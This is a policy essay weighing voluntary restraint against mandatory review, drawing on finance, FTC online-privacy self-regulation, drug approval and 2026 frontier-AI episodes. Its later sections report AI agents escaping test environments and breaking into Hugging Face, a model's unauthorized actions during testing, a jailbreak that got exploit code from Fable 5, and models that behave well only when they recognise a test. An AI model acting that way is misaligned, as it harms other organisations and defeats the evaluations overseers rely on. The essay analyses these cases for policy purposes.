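| Lehman Brothers | 28 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22 to 1 | 33 to 1 |

Leverage rose at these firms between 2003 and 2007, so the new programme failed to restrain it, even if the rule didn't cause the increase. The parent companies had no strict rule before 2004, which weakens the claim that replacing such a rule with a voluntary one brought down the investment banks.

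Defenders of voluntary oversight can also point out that compulsory supervision failed. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with a full-time federal regulator, collapsed the day before Cox ended his programme, and Citigroup survived only with large amounts of public money. The Federal Reserve's bank supervisors had missed LTCM as well. In late 1997 and early 1998, banks told the Federal Reserve in a survey that their procedures for dealing with hedge funds were adequate, and examiners did not check at the time. The SEC even neglected an existing legal reporting requirement. A second audit by Kotz, excerpted by beSpacific, found that nearly a third of brokerages had failed to file required risk documents.

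These failures show that a legal duty does little if officials look for the wrong things or don't enforce it, but they don't show that voluntary oversight worked as well as mandatory oversight. When examiners finally inspected the lenders' dealings with LTCM, they quickly found serious weaknesses at both banks and brokerages, but the SEC could not fully trace those dealings into the brokerages' affiliates.

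### Which premises failed

This history most strongly contradicts the premise that restraint lasts under competition, because GAO named competition for hedge funds' business as one reason lenders had relaxed their standards. A slightly different form of the premise that known cases are a fair sample also failed. Regulators received regular reports from the largest dealers, but the design of those reports left out the most dangerous customer.

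Voluntary oversight also failed to cover some dealers. The Working Group noted in 1999 that a few derivatives dealers belonged to insurers and other companies outside banking and securities regulation. It recommended no new law for them because their market share was small and private discipline seemed to be working. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve had to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG, whose derivatives unit had sold credit default swaps on mortgage securities. By then a federal savings bank regulator supervised AIG's parent company, so official oversight failed as well.

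The evidence on the threat of law is more mixed. The six firms of 1995 were trying to head off Congress, and the five banks of 2004 wanted to avoid European supervision, so government pressure helped create both schemes. But nobody can tell how much the 2000 Act encouraged later carelessness by removing the threat, because cheap credit and rising house prices were encouraging it at the same time.

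The case is a poor test of whether a company will withhold a dangerous product, because the firms promised to share information and hold capital, not to give up a line of business. A bad loan also usually hurts the lender more directly than a misused AI model hurts its developer. Some firms refused to lower their standards for LTCM because they believed it would not tell them enough about its strategies, and their refusal is the closest parallel to the AI labs' restraint in 2026. These firms protected themselves, but LTCM still did business with more than 75 others.

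## Online privacy: how US regulators judged self-regulation from 1998

In July 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, told Congress that a general online privacy law was not yet appropriate, partly because websites were making progress on their own. Ten months later, in May 2000, it asked for such a law, whereas American financial regulators took years to give up on voluntary oversight. In October 2001 a new FTC chairman dropped the request. This case is the closest match to the inference that voluntary restraint makes mandatory review unnecessary, because the FTC drew that inference in writing and published the figures behind it.

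The FTC judged websites by four standards. Notice means telling people what information a site collects and how it will use it. Choice means letting them refuse any use of their information beyond the one they provided it for. Access means letting them see and correct the information, and security means protecting it from theft and misuse.

### The three surveys

In March 1998, FTC staff checked more than 1,400 websites. Among ordinary commercial sites, 92% collected personal information but only 14% posted anything about what they did with it. In their report to Congress that June, Landesberg, Levin and colleagues concluded that effective self-regulation had "not yet taken hold". According to the FTC's announcement, all five commissioners voted to release the report, and fewer than 10% of the 212 children's sites gave parents any control. The FTC asked for a law to protect children, and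 Congress passed one within four months. For adults, the FTC gave the industry more time to regulate itself but also showed Congress a model law to consider if companies failed to improve.

In March 1999 Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, ran two surveys with industry funding. Two thirds of the sites in her main sample now posted some kind of privacy notice. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999) presented this as real progress, and the FTC voted 3–1 that legislation was "not appropriate at this time". American Banker's *FTC Chairman No Need for Web Privacy Legislation* reported that Robert Pitofsky, the FTC's chairman, gave the industry a B+ for its efforts since 1998. Representative Edward Markey said it deserved "a big fat F".

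The FTC did its own survey in February and March 2000. In its report *Privacy Online* (2000), a 3–2 majority of commissioners concluded that industry efforts alone had not been enough, and asked Congress to write the four standards into law and let an agency set the detailed rules.

| Survey | Sample | Any privacy notice | Full privacy policy | All four standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 674 commercial sites | 14% | 2% | Not reported |
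| 1999 | 361 sites on the busiest servers | 66% | 44% | 10% |
| 2000 | 335 sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month | 88% | 62% | 20% |
| 1998 | 111 most popular sites | 71% | 44% | Not reported |
| 1999 | 100 busiest sites | 93% | 81% | 22% |
| 2000 | 91 of the 100 busiest sites | 100% | 97% | 42% |

(The last column for 2000 covers only sites that collected information identifying a person, which nearly all of them did.)

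The rise from 14% to 66% in the share of sites with a notice overstates the improvement. The FTC drew its 1998 sample from a register of commercial sites of every size, while Culnan drew hers from the 7,500 busiest servers, and busy sites were much more likely to post a notice. Landesberg and Mazzarella warned that the two figures were not directly comparable. A fairer comparison is among the most popular sites, where the share rose from 71% to 93%. That is still a substantial improvement, but it came from the companies with the most to lose from bad publicity.

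### What the notices said

A site could earn credit for a notice by posting a single sentence, such as "This is a secure order form". In 2000 the FTC's staff also assessed the content of the notices, but leniently. A site passed on access if it let people correct one item, such as an email address, and on security if it mentioned security at all. Still, only a fifth of the sites in the random sample passed on all four standards (notice, choice, access and security). When judged on notice and choice alone, 41% passed.

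Some of the notices were misleading. One site said that as a general rule it would not disclose personal information, then listed many situations in which it would. Others promised to share information only with a visitor's consent, but obtained that consent through a box they had already ticked. More than half the sites (57%) let other companies place cookies on visitors' computers. These small files can be used to follow a person from site to site, but only 22% of the sites that allowed them told their visitors.

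The survey still measured only what sites promised. Nobody checked whether a site that offered to delete a customer's details did so. Counts of AI companies' published safety frameworks likewise don't measure whether the companies follow them.

However, when the FTC made its 1999 judgement, it already knew of Culnan's finding that only 10% of sites addressed all four standards. Commissioner Sheila Anthony dissented in part for that reason. The majority gave more weight to the growth in notices than to their content. By the time the FTC lost patience with self-regulation, notices had become both more common and more complete. The FTC had never said how many sites would have to meet its standards, or by when, so neither the industry nor Congress could tell in advance what would count as failure.

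### The dissents of 2000

Orson Swindle, one of the two commissioners who voted against the 2000 report, called it "embarrassingly flawed". In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, he pointed out that the 2000 survey used harder questions than Culnan's. When the questions were matched as closely as possible, the share of sites covering all four standards had risen from 10% to 25% in a year, and from 22% to 57% among the busiest sites. He thought it was strange to give up on self-regulation at that point.

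The majority had said voluntary efforts could not ensure that the whole market would follow its leaders. Swindle replied that self-regulation had never achieved this in any industry, so no rate of voluntary adoption could ever be high enough. His objection is a good one for online shopping, because a customer who dislikes one shop's policy can use another. It is much weaker for frontier AI, which also puts people who aren't customers at risk.

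Swindle also complained that the report did not weigh the costs of a law against its benefits. Some small sites had already stopped serving children because of the 1998 law, and one lawyer estimated her clients' compliance costs at $60,000 to $100,000 a year. The majority had cited a forecast that privacy fears could cost online shops up to $18 billion in sales by 2002. Swindle found that the forecast assumed the industry would do nothing and the government would legislate, so it was poor evidence that legislation would bring the sales back.

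The other dissenter, Thomas Leary, agreed that some legislation was appropriate. In his statement, *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), he argued for a legal duty to give clear notice, both online and offline, and no general rules beyond that. Informed customers could then choose the privacy they wanted. He did not want to leave notice to the market, because personal information that has spread "cannot be retrieved", so a customer who later regrets a choice can't undo it. An AI lab that releases a model's weights openly can't retrieve them either.

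Although the vote was 3–2, four of the five commissioners wanted some kind of mandate, and they disagreed mainly about whether it should go beyond disclosure. A mandate had less support elsewhere in the government. WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law* reported that Commerce Secretary William Daley questioned the need for new laws and that Federal Communications Commission chairman William Kennard wanted to give self-regulation more time.

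### The reversal under Muris

Timothy Muris, who became FTC chairman in 2001, set out a new policy that October. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) said the country needed "more law enforcement, not more laws". He promised to increase the FTC's privacy resources by half and to pursue companies that broke their privacy promises.

Muris drew his best argument from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which required financial companies to send customers privacy notices. The companies sent out huge numbers of them, and hardly anyone could understand them. Muris thought regulators should learn from this before imposing something similar on every website. He also doubted that rules should treat online and offline businesses differently, and wanted better evidence on costs.

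But Muris also went back to counting notices. He called the industry's response "impressive" and said that only 2% of sites had posted any form of privacy notice in 1998, compared with 62% two years later. The 2% were actually the sites with a full privacy policy, and 14% had posted a notice of some kind. The 62% came from a sample of much busier sites, and he did not mention that only 20% of that sample had met all four standards.

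Relying on enforcement also gave companies a reason to promise as little as possible, because the FTC could punish a company for breaking a privacy promise but generally couldn't require it to make one. Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked* reports that privacy groups and some of Muris's fellow commissioners made a related complaint: without a law, companies that had already adopted fair practices would be at a disadvantage.

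Muris did not trust voluntary schemes in every field. In the same speech he proposed a national do-not-call list for telemarketers, because consumers had to rely on a voluntary list run by the industry's trade association or ask each company separately. "We can do better," he said. The national registry opened in 2003, and within months people had registered more than 50 million phone numbers.

### The advertisers' opt-out

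In 1999, companies that tracked people across websites to target advertisements set up their own scheme, the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), which offered a way to opt out. In 2000 the FTC's *Online Profiling* described the work of creating effective self-regulation for these companies as "not yet complete". According to *AdChoices Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements*, the FTC called the NAI's principles "a solid self-regulatory scheme" that July but still recommended a law. Congress never passed it.

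The scheme then declined. Dixon (2007), in *The Network Advertising Initiative*, a report for the campaign group World Privacy Forum, judged that it had failed both to protect consumers and to regulate the industry. By the World Privacy Forum's count, the NAI had only two members in 2002 and 2003, and associate members did not have to follow its principles. The opt-out was stored as a cookie, so people who deleted their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted the opt-out. In the World Privacy Forum's tests, the opt-out often failed to work.

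Outsiders also gradually got less information about complaints. In March 2002 TRUSTe, the company that handled complaints for the NAI, listed 30 about the opt-out cookies. From 2005 it gave only the total number of NAI issues resolved, and later it stopped reporting on the NAI separately. Trevor Hughes, the NAI's director, said in ClickZ's *States Could Target Behavioral Sector as Industry Battles for Self-Regulation* that the NAI's tool was not meant to cover every kind of tracking. That fairly answered one complaint, but it didn't explain why the NAI's membership was shrinking.

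After the FTC took up the subject again, the NAI revised its principles in 2008 and had grown to 66 members by the time of *AdChoices Compliance*. One would expect this if the companies' restraint depended on the threat of law. The evidence is only suggestive, because the collapse of internet companies after 2000 also ruined many advertising businesses that might have been members.

### Do Not Track

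In December 2010 the FTC's staff endorsed a simpler method called Do Not Track. A user would change one setting, and the browser would then signal with every page request that the user did not want to be tracked. The signal could not block tracking, so it worked only if the companies that received it chose to comply. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising groups, promised at the White House to honour it.

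Microsoft then decided to turn the signal on by default in its next browser. The alliance told its members that they could ignore a setting that users had not chosen. It had a point, since a default is weak evidence of what somebody wants. But the default also made the promise much more expensive to keep, because advertisers would have had to honour the signal from everyone with a new Windows computer instead of from only a few people.

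A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets the web's technical standards, worked on the details. AdExchanger's *Think Do Not Track Is Defined* describes Marc Groman, the NAI's new director and a former FTC official, attending one of the group's meetings in Amsterdam while the NAI continued to enforce its own rules. The participants could not agree on what counted as tracking. The Digital Advertising Alliance left the talks in 2013, and the consortium closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard.

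A similar browser setting, the Global Privacy Control, has since had more success with legal backing. California requires businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's allegations, including that it had ignored such requests. From January 2027 California will also require browsers to offer such a setting.

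Congress has still not passed the general privacy law that the FTC requested in 2000. Existing federal laws cover particular fields, such as children's data, credit reports and medical records. The most promising general bill passed a House committee 53 to 2 in 2022 but never reached a vote of the full House, and a successor stalled in 2024. Legislators disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. About twenty states have passed general privacy laws. The FTC's 1999 advice to wait probably mattered less than these later disputes.

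### TRUSTe's seals

In its 1999 report, the FTC had found seal programmes encouraging. A seal is a badge that a website may display if a private certifier approves its privacy practices. The largest certifier, TRUSTe, then had more than 500 licensees. In 2000 the FTC found a seal on only 8% of the sites in its random sample and 45% of the busiest sites. Just over half of the sites with seals met all four standards.

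Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether visitors could learn anything useful from a seal. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each online form, then counted the junk mail that arrived. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and checked for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with TRUSTe's list of members.

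Of the 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 sites without a TRUSTe seal. Certified sites were therefore more than twice as likely to fail, so the seal should have made visitors more suspicious. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or email forms, which have more ways to fail.

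Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, in which the people most eager to buy something are the ones the seller should least want as customers. A dubious site gains more from being certified as honest than a famous shop does. TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves, and it earned a fee from each site it certified. It had decided that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. Similarly, heavy polluters were more likely to belong to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

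The study is limited because SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules did not directly cover. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. In reply to an early version, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both statements could be true even if the seal attracted worse sites than average.

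A stricter certifier, BBBOnLine, did better, with only three of its 287 certified sites failing the tests. The numbers are too small for the difference to be statistically significant. But BBBOnLine's checks were slow, it had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed its privacy programme to new applicants. The lenient certifier had attracted far more business, and lenient regulators could do the same if AI developers were allowed to choose among competing private ones.

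In November 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers about its promise to recertify its members every year. According to the FTC (2015), TRUSTe had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It had also let clients continue to describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the charges, according to The Register's *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges* (2014).

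TRUSTe's chief executive replied that the company had missed less than 10% of its checks and had reviewed most of the affected clients every other year, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014). This makes the lapse less serious, but it lasted about seven years. The FTC acted against TRUSTe fifteen years after it suggested, in 1999, that it might one day examine whether seal programmes really protected privacy.

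### The cost of privacy law

Supporters of light regulation can point to the American internet industry's success without a general privacy law. Anupam Chander, a legal scholar, argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that weak privacy rules helped American companies overtake European and Asian rivals. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found some support for this in *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (2011). After European countries restricted the tracking of internet users in the early 2000s, banner advertisements there became about 65% less effective at making people say they would buy a product. Such a loss could be serious because advertising paid for many free services. But American companies also had more venture capital and a huge domestic market, and nobody can say how much of their success came from the privacy rules.

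Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, provides a better test. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States. Relative to the US, the number of venture deals in the EU fell by about 18%, and the average deal shrank by about 40%. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They estimated that the law caused about a third of the apps to leave the store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

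The GDPR may also have helped the largest companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after the law took effect, the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%. They dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. The drop in supplier use and the rise in concentration had both faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

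These studies are strong evidence that a broad privacy law can be expensive, and Swindle was right that the FTC should have tried to estimate the cost before asking for one. But they measure investment, apps and market shares, and don't measure the value of the privacy that people gained. They also don't support the FTC's reasoning in 1999, because a law can cost more than it is worth even when an industry regulates itself badly. In that case, the honest argument against the law is that it costs too much, rather than that the industry behaves well.

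## Whether mandatory review would do better

Mandatory review of AI could be expensive, as Europe's privacy law has been. Even if the companies' restraint is unreliable, supporters of mandatory review still have to show that it would stop enough dangerous releases to justify its cost.

### When review is worth its cost

Suppose a reviewer examines every frontier model before release. On average, the review is worth having if

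p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the company would otherwise release a dangerous model, q is the chance that the review would stop that release, L is the loss the release would cause, and C is the cost of the review. C includes delay, and also the cost of blocking safe models by mistake.

Suppose, using invented figures, that C is $1 billion, L is $1 trillion and q is one half. The review then saves p × $500 billion on average, so it pays for itself if p is above 0.2%, or one dangerous release in every 500 decisions. By the rule of three, it would take about 1,500 decisions without a dangerous release to show that p is below 0.2%. At 50 decisions a year, this would take 30 years, and outsiders would need some way to know that none of the 1,500 models was dangerous.

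Here p is a share of all the models a company might release, including harmless ones. If one model in ten is dangerous and companies wrongly release 5% of the dangerous ones, p is 0.5%. Review would therefore still be worth having even if companies made the right choice with 95% of dangerous models.

A weak or expensive review reverses the result. The table keeps L at $1 trillion.

| Cost of review (C) | Chance of stopping a dangerous release (q) | Review pays if p is above | Decisions without a failure needed to show p is lower |
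|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| $1 billion | 5% | 2% | About 150 |
| $50 billion | 50% | 10% | About 30 |
| $50 billion | 5% | 100% | None |

In the last row, review would cost more than the losses it prevented even if every model were dangerous. The size of the loss matters just as much. California's law counts damage above $1 billion as a catastrophe, but a review that cost $1 billion could never be worth it if it could prevent at most $1 billion in damage. A critic can fairly object that a big enough guess for L will justify any review. Nobody can measure L, but we have some evidence about q and C.

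The value of q depends on why the company would get the decision wrong. If the company knows about a danger but would release the model anyway to keep up with a rival, almost any reviewer with the power to block the release could stop it. If the company has missed the danger, a reviewer who runs the same tests will probably miss it too.

The type of review also matters. A duty to disclose that cost $10 million per model would pay for itself once p was above 0.1%, even if it stopped only one dangerous release in a hundred. On these figures, disclosure is easier to justify than the $1 billion review that stops half of all dangerous releases.

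### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government showed in June 2026 how much damage a mistaken intervention could do. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get round its safeguards, according to Anthropic. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive work.

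Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials saw their report. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, which retells other outlets' reporting, gives the government's side. A White House official said the administration had checked the findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof". Officials urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei asked for more time and information, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

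The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that day.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

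Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak had never been dangerous. Many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 only denied attackers what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

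Anthropic was defending its own product, and the public has to take its word for the test results. The company also reported that CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". But Axios noted in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that outsiders did not know what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department. Officials had to act before they knew whether the technique would unlock anything worse. That could justify suspending the model for a few days while experts compared it with others already on sale, but a 19-day suspension is harder to defend.

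The episode suggests a high C and a modest q in the condition. Ordinary users lost a product, and the defenders who used Mythos 5 lost access for two weeks. Prelaunch testing of Fable 5 did not prevent the jailbreak that Amazon found within days. If the jailbreak was harmless, the testers missed no real danger, but even weeks of testing by two governments can't find everything.

### Improvised power and statutory procedure

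Anthropic and Dean Ball, who wrote about the episode in Hyperdimensional, both blamed the improvised use of power. Ball argued that the government had swung within weeks from very loose control to extreme caution, without publishing a policy that anyone could analyse or criticise. Both wanted a statute. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it asked for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all frontier developers.

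An opponent of mandatory review could conclude instead that a statute would give the officials who acted too hastily in June, or people like them, a permanent power to block. They might also use it against companies they disliked. Earlier in 2026, the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Fable 5's suspension may have been unrelated to that dispute, but a company in Anthropic's position can't be sure.

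This is a serious objection to giving officials broad discretion, but the absence of a mandate did not protect Anthropic. Ten days before the suspension, the president had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing. The government still used export controls to block Fable 5. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in the use of such controls. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described his department's role as a licensing authority would, writing that it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted by CyberScoop.

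Bove pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at will. Under such pressure, a company may agree to demands that no legislature has approved. Anthropic afterwards promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models, as well as computing power for their tests.

A statute could have changed the outcome in June if it had allowed a suspension only when a model gave attackers significantly more help than products already on sale did. Officials would then have had to compare Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 before suspending it, or soon afterwards. If they had also been required to give written reasons, Anthropic would have known what to fix, and a deadline could have ended the suspension sooner.

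But such a law would leave export controls in place, and a president who disliked the reviewer's decision could use them again. To prevent that, Congress would also have to limit the use of other powers against a model that had passed review. A president would have good reason to resist such limits, especially on national security grounds. The episode is stronger evidence for set procedures than against mandatory review, but the procedures would help only if officials could not bypass them.

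### California's first year

California's SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI, takes the milder approach of requiring disclosure. A large developer must publish its safety framework and review it every year. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. Anthropic supported the bill, but two technology industry groups opposed it, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

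The first alleged breach came early. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

The law's reporting rules then failed to cover the most important incident of the year, the break-in at Hugging Face. The state said the break-in fell below the threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The statute defines a critical incident mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the agents had hurt nobody. An attack by 700 agents on another company is an obvious warning sign, so a law meant to collect evidence about AI risks should have required a report. Even OpenAI seems to have thought the law too weak. In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation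 from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted California to strengthen it.

The public also can't tell how many incidents companies did report. The text of the law, reproduced by CounselStack, exempts the reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services only has to publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. Secrecy may make companies more candid with officials, as it does for nuclear plants, but it left outsiders little usable evidence from the law's first year.

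California therefore pursued OpenAI by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then issued a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can punish a company and expose its internal records, but only after the harm has occurred.

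Experts disagree about how much to expect from such a law. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argued that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent", when safety requires proof that companies do what they say. Although AEI had predicted little benefit from government vetting of models, its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

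*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took a middle position. It called California's SB 53 a "critical first step" that lets companies design their own precautions while giving officials some means of checking their claims. It also said the state needed better evaluators and fuller reports of serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, though they did so before anyone could measure SB 53's effect on safety.

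California may soon go much further. On 18 November state officials recommended that the state set safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They also recommended a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Two recent state laws prepare for this by creating a framework for independent verification bodies and a register of AI auditors. The recommendations would raise both q and C. A shutdown power without a clear standard of proof could lead to another case like Fable 5.

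### European enforcement

The European Commission has had stronger powers than California since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate or restrict a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of annual turnover. Its AI Office began demanding information in the autumn. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's break-ins. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, including on whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape from.

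Two companies known for their restraint volunteered less information than a regulator thought it needed, and the regulator could require more. This is evidence against the claim that mandatory review would add nothing. The extra answers might turn out to be unimportant, but nobody would find out without the legal power to require them.

The Commission has been slow, however. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or be delayed until January. By then, nearly five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had released two more flagship models. An investigation this slow may deter later carelessness, but it can't stop a dangerous release.

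The law may not cover the problem. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though some lawyers doubt it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the July break-in, which OpenAI did, but may not cover future incidents. European and Californian legislators both wrote mandatory laws before the summer of 2026, and it is unclear whether either one covers the year's most alarming events. This should lower estimates of q for the next law, at least in its first years.

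### The unpublished federal framework

On 4 August, the White House and AI companies discussed a voluntary framework under which the companies would give the government access to a model at least 30 days before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that the framework applies only to models with the most advanced hacking abilities. If so, it could not stop the release of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon but lacks those hacking abilities.

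The White House did not publish the terms, so outsiders can't estimate the framework's other effects. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, as Hassabis proposed, but that doesn't justify hiding the criteria for choosing models or the consequences of failure.

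The 30-day period gives some idea of what delay might cost. If a mandatory review of that length had begun on 7 August, when OpenAI announced its pause on GPT-6 Astra, it would have ended three days after the model's actual release. It would not have delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released. A review costs little if it runs while a company is already waiting for its own reasons, but far more if it holds back a safe model that the company could have sold at once. If each day's delay costs the company and its users $50 million, 30 days costs $1.5 billion, more than the whole cost of review in the first example.

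### Scarce evaluators and missed dangers

A government can pass a law requiring model tests much faster than it can find people to run them. Money should be less of an obstacle than hiring. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI is short $69 million a year, which is tiny compared with the cost of delaying even one major product. Twenty studies a year as large as METR's at Anthropic would need only about a dozen full-time staff, but even that many suitable experts would be hard to recruit.

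Even if government reviews were better staffed, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass both the company's review and the government's. Government reviewers would add most if they used different methods from the company's, looked at its internal records and spoke to its staff. The OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the break-in at Hugging Face could also have warned an embedded evaluator.

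Testing is also risky, since the attack on Hugging Face and Claude Mythos 5's unauthorized actions both happened during tests. A mandate would mean more tests in more places. An outside evaluator would need security at least as good as the developer's, a requirement that belongs in C.

A check before release can't establish how a model will behave over its whole time on the market. Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks, including serious ones, for every model. A reviewer therefore needs some power to reconsider its approval later, and the Fable 5 episode shows why the rules for using that power matter as much as the rules for the first approval.

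### Delay and error in drug approval

Drug regulators have faced the same trade-off for decades. In their most famous success, in the early 1960s, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, already on sale in Europe, without better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 in the United States. It reached some American patients without approval because the company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors. Kelsey had no control over those samples, just as regulators who review AI models only at the point of sale have no control over what companies do with them internally.

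The FDA misses many dangers too. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new medicines that the agency approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, or 32%, the FDA later issued a serious new warning or safety notice, or the maker withdrew the drug. Only three were withdrawn, so most of the drugs remained useful. But the FDA missed these problems even with results from clinical trials on people, and AI evaluators have nothing as good.

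Delays caused by mandatory review can do a lot of harm. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, and concluded that the law did more harm than good. Critics replied that fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too, so the law can't explain the whole decline.

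A later reform gives a cleaner estimate. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to decide most applications within a year. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster approval saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of patients' lives, and that unsafe drugs took away no more than 56,000, even on pessimistic assumptions. Much of the earlier delay therefore added little safety, and the FDA could reduce it without giving up its power to refuse a drug.

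Deadlines may also make review less safe. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the analysis, but any short-staffed agency could plausibly rush a review to meet a deadline. OpenAI's proposal to let a release go ahead when CAISI misses its deadline would increase the risk to safety.

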